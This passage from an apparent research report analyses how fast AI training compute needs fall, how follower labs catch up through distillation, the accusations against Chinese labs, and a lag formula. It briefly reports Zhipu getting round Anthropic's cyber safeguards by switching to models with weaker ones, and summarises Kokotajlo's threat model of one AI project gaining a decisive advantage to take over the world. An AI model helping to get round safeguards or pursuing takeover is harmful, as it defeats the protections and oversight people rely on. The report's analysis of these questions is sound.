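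The same exercise supports his broader complaint that the method is fragile. At level 15, the yearly factor stays between 8 and 13 whichever model is left out. At level 10, which has only three record-setters, it ranges from 1.2 to 10 million (own arithmetic from Scher's slopes). When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, the line at level 50 gave a yearly factor above 10¹⁶. Scher replied that he had never relied on any single number, and that even the lower end of his results was mostly above his earlier belief of 3 times a year.

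The lines are also biased because the data leave out models with no compute estimate. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass every level up to 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 8.3, had already passed the lowest level, but it is left out, so the line for that level starts from GPT-4's much larger training run and probably falls too steeply. At the top of the scale, o1 is also left out. It would have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute.

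Records can also fall without any improvement in training methods. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer and period, and found that those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. With this much variation, each new batch of models has a fair chance of including one that needed unusually little compute, and the analysis counts only the model that needed the least. Errors in the compute estimates have the same effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, until he found that Epoch's database had the wrong compute for one of Alibaba's models and for Aya Expanse 8B.

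Shah had two further reasons to think the rates too high. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, or to have let test questions slip into the training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length, so training compute no longer reflects the full cost of a result. Scher thinks the second point matters little for catastrophic risk, because the cost of any one dangerous task is small. He cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. Shah answered that models are still far from being able to do catastrophic things that cheaply, and that running cost does matter for the economically useful tasks at the edge of their ability. The Qwen pair supports Shah's view for a company that has to serve millions of users, at least, though a criminal who needs only one success can afford the extra tokens.

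Shah still agreed that a factor of 3 per year is too low for catching up, and called a factor of 16 to 26 reasonable, perhaps slightly high, as a description of benchmark scores.

### Where the lower estimates come from

The standard figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023. The paper measures how well a model predicts text and counts only gains from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out gains from later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year, so it is compatible with most of the later estimates.

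Ho and colleagues (2025) worked from benchmark scores instead, and got three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given score falls. Their main method uses the log-linear relation. If better software adds 0.3 units a year and the slope k is 0.168, the same score needs e^(0.3/0.168), or about 6 times, less compute each year. A regression on all models at once gives 20 times. In an appendix, they also fitted lines through record-setting models, much as Scher did, and found a median reduction of about 10 times a year, with a range from 2 to 400. They considered that approach too unreliable for the main text. Scher objects that their preferred method depends on a slope from just twelve models. Both criticisms seem fair, and neither method is clearly better.

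Statistical models of this kind can also go wrong by assuming that all developers have equally good software at a given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the estimates in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers found.

Mertens and colleagues allow for differences between developers, and the rate of decline they find depends heavily on whose progress one counts. Methods that spread through the whole field cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between the study's earliest period, centred on spring 2023, and its latest, centred on late 2024. That is about 3.5 times a year for the average model (own arithmetic). The least compute that any of ten major developers would need to score 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell faster, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4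 FLOP, a factor of 50. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. If these last two declines took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, they come to about 6 and about 60 times a year (own arithmetic).

The same dataset thus yields estimates of 3.5, 6 or 60 times a year. The highest agrees with Scher's weighted mean, but 15% is a low bar, and small models that do well on a single benchmark are the most likely to have trained for it. The results also depend on the subject tested. On a test of hard competition mathematics, the saving from shared methods was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some companies had targeted mathematics.

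### The price of running a model

Training is a one-off cost, and a company that serves a model also pays for every answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast that second cost falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Then they fitted

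log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + a × log-odds of the score + b × time

where b gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. On graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year for models that offered the best combination of price and score at their release. Software engineering gave a similar average, from only 19 models. Across all models, including those that were never a good buy, the fall was a little over half as fast.

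Prices can fall without better methods, because chips get cheaper and competition squeezes profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting firm can offer and which therefore sell at close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining price decline was about 3-fold a year.

Studies of price per token alone find much faster declines. Scher calculates a weighted mean decline of 82-fold a year and a median of 37-fold. Newer models cost less per token but use many more tokens, so the price of a finished task falls more slowly. At the frontier, the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Scher took the price data as a small reason to lower his estimate for training.

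| Quantity | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for a given accuracy in predicting text (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Training compute, average model (Mertens and colleagues) | 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold (own arithmetic) |
| Training compute, from the log-linear slope (Ho and colleagues) | to 2025 | 6-fold |
| Training compute, cheapest model, median of several levels (Ho and colleagues) | to 2025 | 10-fold |
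| Training compute, cheapest model, median of twelve levels (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | 16-fold |
| Training compute, cheapest model, weighted mean (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | 57-fold |
| Price of running a benchmark (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| The same price without hardware and margins (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 3-fold |

### Three figures of about three

The table lists a factor of 3 twice, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed a similar factor of about 4 a year. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this agreement is a coincidence. He says he has no experience of training language models, but his main distinctions are sound.

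He thinks the 3-fold figure for pre-training mostly reflects growth in scale, because the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. If developers had adopted it in 2018 and then only enlarged their models, the 2024 study's method would still show algorithmic progress. A commenter on the essay doubts that the method makes this mistake, because it could in principle compare models of the same size from different years. But size and date rise together so closely in the data that the two are hard to separate.

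This objection barely applies to the record-setting method. Making the largest models larger does not lower the minimum compute among models that score 30, unless the model with that minimum learned from one of the largest.

Amodei's figure covers what he calls compute multipliers, innovations that let a company get the same result for less money. Byrnes calculates that 4-fold a year over the seven or so years of Amodei's work on these models would multiply to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds too large to believe, though Amodei may have meant only the recent rate. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems in connecting them cut the share of their power it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back up to 60%. This is a real 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at full value should not count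 it again.

Byrnes accepts the 3-fold fall in running costs and attributes most of it to distillation, the training of small models on the outputs of larger ones. A commenter objected that distillation should produce a single jump, not a continuing trend. Byrnes replied that the larger models keep improving, so each year a smaller model can reach a given score.

Byrnes's own estimate of progress in core learning algorithms is far lower, at perhaps 10-fold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, on top of the Transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He raised the figure from 3- to 5-fold partly because another commenter listed 15 newer techniques that the underlying experiments never tested. He believes that better training data accounts for much of the remaining progress. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* summarises a small-scale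 study of pre-training from 2019 to 2025 that came to the same conclusion. This would help explain why benchmark scores give higher catch-up rates than text prediction does. Training data that resembles the test raises the score a good deal, but does little to help a model predict a fixed body of ordinary text.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better data 8-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, and software better fitted to the chips 2.5-fold. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or only about 1.9-fold a year (own arithmetic).

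This is much slower than the rates for recent models. Catching up may have sped up since 2023. Costs may also fall fastest soon after the first developer achieves a capability, while the method is still inefficient. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in prices, which fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on the science questions and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

The compute needed to match a recent model's benchmark scores falls over time, and about 10-fold a year seems a sensible central estimate. This is also Epoch AI's best guess, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year. At 10-fold a year, the compute needed would fall about threefold in six months, compared with nearly eightfold at 60-fold a year (own arithmetic). The compute needed to match the model in everyday use probably falls more slowly, because followers can train for the benchmarks.

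### The forecast for September 2026

Scher and Shah expressed their disagreement as forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the least of any model at that level. Scher and Shah each predicted how little training compute a model would need, a year later, to score 65.

| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
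|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

The forecasts are close, which surprised Scher. Shah explained that he expected real catch-up to be slower than a forecast of index scores would suggest.

The date has passed without a clear result because the index's scale has changed. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tests early in 2026, which lowered the best models' scores from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The firm revised it again in June and twice in September. On the June version, the best model of any size scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That is below the forecast's threshold of 65, so the forecast only makes sense if the threshold is converted to the new scale.

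The threshold can be roughly converted using V3.2-Exp's revised score of 32.9, which appears in Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, a listing that republishes Artificial Analysis data but doesn't name the version of the index. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a small model from April 2026, is one model that may have passed that level at low cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave an updated edition a score of 50 at the end of July, ten points more than the original. The original therefore scored 40, well above 32.9 unless the two scores come from very different versions of the index.

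V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). By the rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, it would meet Scher's central forecast only if DeepSeek had trained it on about 2.4 trillion tokens, and Shah's only with about 3.8 trillion (own arithmetic). Both amounts are implausibly small for a model of this kind, since Alibaba had already used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. With 18 trillion tokens, V4 Flash would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a third of the compute behind V3.2-Exp. That is within Scher's interval but above Shah's.

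This is only an upper bound, however, because V4 Flash scores several points above the target and a smaller model may have reached it with less compute. There are many candidates. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model a score of 144 on the ECI. It ranked 10th of 142 models at its release and now ranks 100th of 242, so about ninety more models score above it. A model that used as little compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B would fall inside both intervals, but matching the central forecasts would require a further reduction of roughly 2.6-fold for Shah's and 4-fold for Scher's (own arithmetic). Without compute estimates for the small models of 2026, we can't tell whether any of them achieved this.

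Post-training also makes it harder for later studies to settle the question. The July edition of V4 Flash has the same architecture as the April edition but scores ten points higher, so the gain probably came from additional post-training. Scher's compute figures generally leave out post-training because he assumed it used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for nearly all the models he studied. If developers now use much more compute for post-training, counting only pre-training would make the ten-point gain appear to have required no extra compute.

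## Why following is cheaper than leading

Some of the fall in compute costs helps everyone. A cleaner dataset or a more efficient network design makes the leader's next model cheaper too. A follower gains ground only from savings that help it more than they help the leader. As Epoch AI points out in its essay on developers with little compute, a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. Followers can save because they know that a goal is reachable and can learn the leader's methods, hire its staff or train on its models' outputs. Having less compute also pushes them to use it more efficiently. These savings vary widely in how much they favor followers over the leader.

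### Knowing that it can be done

A leader pays for its failed ideas as well as its successful ones. Once it has shown that an approach works, followers can drop the alternatives and put their people and chips into that one. Epoch AI calls this a "four-minute mile" effect, a reference to the running barrier that several athletes broke soon after the first one did.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is an example from outside language models. DeepMind announced its results in late 2020 but held back most of the details until it published a paper in July 2021. On the same day as that paper, about seven months after the announcement, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, its own version based on a rough outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. By Epoch's estimate, it took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP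 to train, roughly half as much as AlphaFold 2, though Epoch guesses that AlphaFold 2 still made better use of its compute. The case shows how fast an outsider can get close, but it is weaker evidence that following saves compute, because RoseTTAFold was also less accurate.

Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch has heard that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. This is hearsay, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement. If the report is true, the news alone helped a great deal, and it helped Anthropic, one of the richest developers, as much as it helped DeepSeek. Proof that something works helps every follower catch up with the first mover, but does little to close the gap between rich and poor developers.

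A faster frontier supplies more such proofs, but it also means that a follower falls further behind during any delay. Suppose a follower understands a new method on the day of its release and needs a three-month training run to use it. At the recent pace, the frontier moves nearly 4 points on the ECI in that time, about twice as far as it did before April 2024 (own arithmetic).

### Methods and the people who know them

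Followers can read a leader's papers, work out unpublished methods from public facts, or pick them up through gossip. Economists call this a spillover. One study that Epoch AI cites found that when other firms working on similar technologies raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3%. Market value doesn't convert into compute, but Epoch doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold deficit in compute.

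MiniMax and Zhipu both use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that followers can't simply copy finished methods. Even with a published method, a follower presumably still has to find out which settings work with its own data and at its own scale.

Published research may now help the leaders more than the followers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US Congress that American companies have pulled back from sharing their best research, while many Chinese developers release model weights with detailed technical reports. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) also notes that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in those reports. OpenAI can therefore read how DeepSeek built its models, while DeepSeek has to guess at OpenAI's methods. A faster frontier produces more methods worth copying,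 but followers benefit only if those methods become known outside the leading companies.

Staff who change employers can take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, but others move the opposite way, especially from universities to large companies. Higher salaries help the leaders recruit and keep researchers. According to Epoch, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries remain about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

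The movement of staff between China and the United States probably benefits the leader, but between two rich American companies it could well benefit the follower, which can match the leader's pay. When the frontier moves faster, a new recruit brings more recent progress, but that knowledge also goes out of date sooner. Epoch offers no evidence on which effect is larger.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

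In its original technical sense, distillation trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders use the simpler method of sending the teacher many questions, filtering the answers, and training their own model to predict the text of the good ones. This training step, called supervised fine-tuning, works best when the answers include the teacher's reasoning. The student then only has to imitate a way of solving a problem that the teacher may have needed long trial and error to find.

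The amount of data can be small. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, each around 5,000 tokens, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. That is about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 18 trillion Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen2.5. Epoch AI gives the results on three tests: AIME, a hard mathematics competition; MATH, which has easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

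| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond | Training compute relative to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 86% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 38% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 19% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 4% |

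The last column is this report's own calculation. It uses the usual rule of thumb for training compute and assumes that Alibaba trained every size on 18 trillion tokens. It counts both pre-training and distillation, though distillation adds almost nothing. By this estimate, the 32-billion-parameter model took nearly as much compute as R1. Distillation let the model's makers skip the reinforcement learning and research behind R1's reasoning, but it saved hardly any training compute. The smaller models took much less compute, but they also lose the most performance.

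How much they lose depends on the test. The smallest model's score is 86% of R1's on MATH but only 36% of R1's on AIME (own arithmetic). On GPQA Diamond it scores 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A company that published only the MATH result could claim to have matched most of R1's performance with a twenty-fifth of the compute.

Epoch therefore looked for evidence on broader ability, and found little. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled from the full versions, probably have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini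 models do clearly worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. From this evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. It would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same range of skills.

### Why a follower still needs its own reinforcement learning

Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* why imitation isn't enough to build the best reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts have to come from the model in training, because the aim is to correct what that model does, so a follower can't replace them with a rival's outputs. Generating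 the attempts takes most of the compute.

A follower can still use a stronger model for secondary parts of this process, such as writing practice tasks, grading attempts, and cleaning up existing data. Lambert also describes paid access to a leading model as a way to get more compute without owning chips. For a company that has money but can't buy enough chips, getting into a banned service is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of them.

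In the summer of 2026, Lambert argued that distillation was becoming less important as developers did more reinforcement learning. His later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes distillation mainly as a way to get started in a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A follower could collect a frontier model's answers to similar problems and fine-tune on them, but its model would still need a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning to perform like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

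He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of open reasoning datasets have had trouble switching to newer, stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better. Nobody seems to know in advance which teacher will suit a given student, so developers have to run experiments to choose one, and these also take compute.

Distillation also isn't limited to followers copying leaders. The investment firm Sequoia Capital writes that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning its model Inkling. But a leader can learn little from the outputs of a model weaker than its own, so of all the ways to save, distillation most clearly favours followers.

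### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says that the companies went through resellers to get it. It claims high confidence in its identifications, which it based on account data, technical traces and, in some cases, reports from other companies. OpenAI had complained to Congress about DeepSeek earlier the same month, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

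Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extends the charge to seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
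| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

The September counts cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They also include very different uses. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and kept exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up data it had already collected.

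None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June, when it was reported that Anthropic had accused it in a letter to American lawmakers. China's state-owned Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said distillation was common across the industry and the accusation was meant to hold China back. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported his remarks three months before Anthropic named SenseTime as well. China's embassy in Washington has denied the American accusations and says Beijing attaches great importance to intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial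 intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes critics' point that American developers have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission, which bears on whether the complaint is fair but not on whether the copying took place.

The American government has since backed the companies. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

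### How much the copying was worth

The accusations are much better evidence of how much distillation took place than of how much it helped. From the February figures, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, which could meaningfully improve a model's later training. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he considered a set ten times larger quite reasonable. Even so, he did not think distillation was a crucial factor in what these companies could do, and he doubted that anyone could measure in months how much it affected their lag.

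The later figures weaken part of that assessment. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times what Anthropic reported in February. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the low end of Lambert's range, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, or 75 times the Olmo 3 set (own arithmetic). But the volume of data is a poor guide to its value, because repetitive answers add little and, as Lambert notes, data from some teacher models unexpectedly makes the student model worse.

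Anthropic claims that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, but it does not publish the size of the gains. Anthropic also competes with these companies and argues that their dependence on its models strengthens the case for chip export controls, so its claim about the gains needs independent support.

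The September advisory accuses the Chinese companies of deliberately and systematically distilling U.S. models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A White House memo from April made similar accusations but said that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Chan told Congress that the campaigns are serious, but that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. This mixed evidence suggests that distillation gives followers a substantial shortcut in particular skills and a smaller one in general ability.

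There is direct evidence that a faster frontier helps companies that take this shortcut. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. No other way of copying responds so quickly, though MiniMax still had to train on the answers it collected. Given the timing, Lambert thinks Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were probably not trained on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, although those answers could help later models.

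### What happens when the best models are not for sale

A follower can't distil a model it can't query. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It later kept Mythos 5 from the general public too. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil either model. All the distillation campaigns it found targeted models that anyone outside the restricted regions could buy access to.

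A leader that restricts release can improve its internal models quickly while selling only older or weaker ones. Followers then have to use the released models as teacher models, which may improve more slowly than the frontier. They still learn from the leader's announcements that better performance is possible.

Leaders can also sell a model but withhold what makes its answers useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. According to Lambert, answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. Anthropic also added stronger safeguards against cyber misuse to Fable, its best generally available model, and says these foiled Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's cyber skills. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. One company's restrictions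 therefore do little to protect a skill that a competitor's model also has.

Z.ai's next model suggests that the restriction may have delayed followers only briefly in this field. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in cyber and hacking abilities, according to Ruberry. That was less than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, a slightly shorter lag than the 6 to 7 months that Epoch estimates for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. If Anthropic's account is right, Z.ai reached that level without distilling Mythos, using the outputs of another company's model, public data on software vulnerabilities, and its own reinforcement learning. The lag might have been longer if the other company had restricted its model too, but the episode doesn't show by how much.

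Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation altogether would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent companies most, because large ones have their own data, such as Xiaomi's from its devices and ByteDance's from its video services. By contrast, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and closed the gaps in its export controls, but this estimate does not separate the effects of the two policies. Lambert found that weaker models often make better teachers, which suggests that withholding only the very best models would have a modest effect.

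Leaders would also lose customers if they set stricter limits. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop while a model is open to outside developers, and he does not expect a leading company to give up that business soon.

### Making do with less compute

Followers also find savings of their own, which is the only way one could overtake the leader. Chinese developers have worked especially hard on running costs. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek developed, and Z.ai adopted, a form of sparse attention in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to store its parameters as four-bit numbers, which take up less memory and make the model cheaper to run. Chan attributes this focus on efficiency largely to a shortage of chips caused by export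 controls and smaller budgets.

Having less compute may also encourage bolder research. Epoch AI notes that a failed experiment wastes less in a small training run than in one many times larger, so leaders have reason to stay with methods they trust. But testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and some methods save a larger share of compute in large runs. Most of the major advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Leaders can also adopt what followers publish, and American companies are working on low-precision formats themselves. Epoch concludes that developers with more compute probably have the advantage in innovation.

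However, a shortage of compute limits a single model less than it limits a whole industry. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, argued this in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025). He compared compute to production lines. A manufacturer with few of them can still build one flagship product, but it can't build many products or sell them widely. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a follower with a tenth as much compute could in principle match the leader's largest training run if it gave up running experiments and serving customers.

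Followers have kept up their experiments and cut back elsewhere. DeepSeek's V4 handles only text, which a Chinese technology blogger attributes to a shortage of computing power and cash. Lawfare reports that V4 came out late because DeepSeek first tried, and failed, to train it on Huawei chips. These cutbacks don't depend directly on the pace of the frontier. But if a faster frontier means larger training runs, each flagship model will take up a larger share of a follower's compute.

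### What remains of a tenfold deficit

Epoch AI doubts that all these savings together can make up for having a tenth of the compute. It expects distillation to reduce the disadvantage several-fold and the other channels to add little, because they help leaders too. Epoch is not very confident in this view and says a large breakthrough in methods could overturn it.

The log-linear relation gives a rough estimate of how much such a reduction shortens the lag. With the average slope from Ho and colleagues, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good software would trail by about eight months of frontier progress. If copying cut the compute it needed by a factor of three, it would trail by a little over four months (own arithmetic). The measured lags of around four to eight months fall within this range, but the match is suggestive at best because the slope is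 uncertain and the actual compute ratio varies between pairs of models.

Followers may also have more compute than outsiders estimate. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and a criminal case in which American prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted to China. If published estimates omit such compute, they understate what following cost.

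## How the pace of the frontier changes a follower's lag and cost

Followers have recently trailed the frontier by roughly four to eight months. If the frontier speeds up, that lag can shrink, hold steady or grow, depending on how much of the speedup the follower shares. The compute a follower needs to hold its place can rise even while its lag shrinks.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), an early argument on this question, contains a mistake that is easy to make. It considers a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast and with many projects taking part. Many people expected that no project in such a world could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one could.

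Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. In naval warfare, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage. A leader could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. Every project can use the public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets finds new ideas faster than its rivals. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb.

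He later withdrew the argument because he had treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. When everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

He explained the difference with two identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks much more in time. For example, two cars 30 metres apart are three seconds apart at 10 metres per second, but only 0.6 seconds apart if the wind takes both to 50 metres per second (own arithmetic).

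In AI, the distance between the cars corresponds to the capability gap, and the seconds between them correspond to the lag. A shorter lag doesn't necessarily make a lead less valuable. If the leader's advantage comes from what its models can do and its rivals' can't, it keeps that advantage as long as the capability gap stays the same.

### A formula for the lag

The leader and the follower both get more compute each year, and a capability gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has reached it. A simple formula combines these two sources of progress. The formula and the results derived from it below are this report's own calculations.

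Suppose the leader and the follower both multiply their training compute by g each year, so that the leader always has D times as much as the follower. Suppose also that the compute needed for a capability starts to fall as soon as the leader reaches it, and keeps falling by a factor of r each year. If the leader reached some capability with an amount of compute F, then L years later:

compute still needed = F × r^(−L)

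follower's compute = F × g^L ÷ D

The follower reaches the capability when the two amounts are equal. That happens when (g × r)^L = D, so the lag in years is

L = log D / (log g + log r)

Any base of logarithm gives the same answer.

In the base case, D = 10, g = 5 and r = 16, so the lag is 0.53 years, or 6.3 months. In that time the compute needed falls 4.3-fold and the follower's compute grows 2.3-fold, which together close the tenfold deficit.

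All three inputs are rough. The ratio of ten is close to one estimate for the two leading countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts the United States' AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's. Fivefold annual growth is a little above the historical rate of 4.1-fold. The catch-up rate of 16 is the median of the twelve trend lines in MIRI's analysis. If that rate were 10, the central estimate from the wider evidence, the lag would be 7.1 months.

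The lag grows with the logarithm of D, so large differences in compute produce modest lags. Each doubling of D adds 1.9 months in the base case, and a leader with a hundred times the follower's compute would be about a year ahead. This may help explain the observation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that American advantages in computing and investment have not produced durable capability gaps. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion. If that twelvefold difference in investment became an equal difference in compute, it would add less than seven months to the lag.

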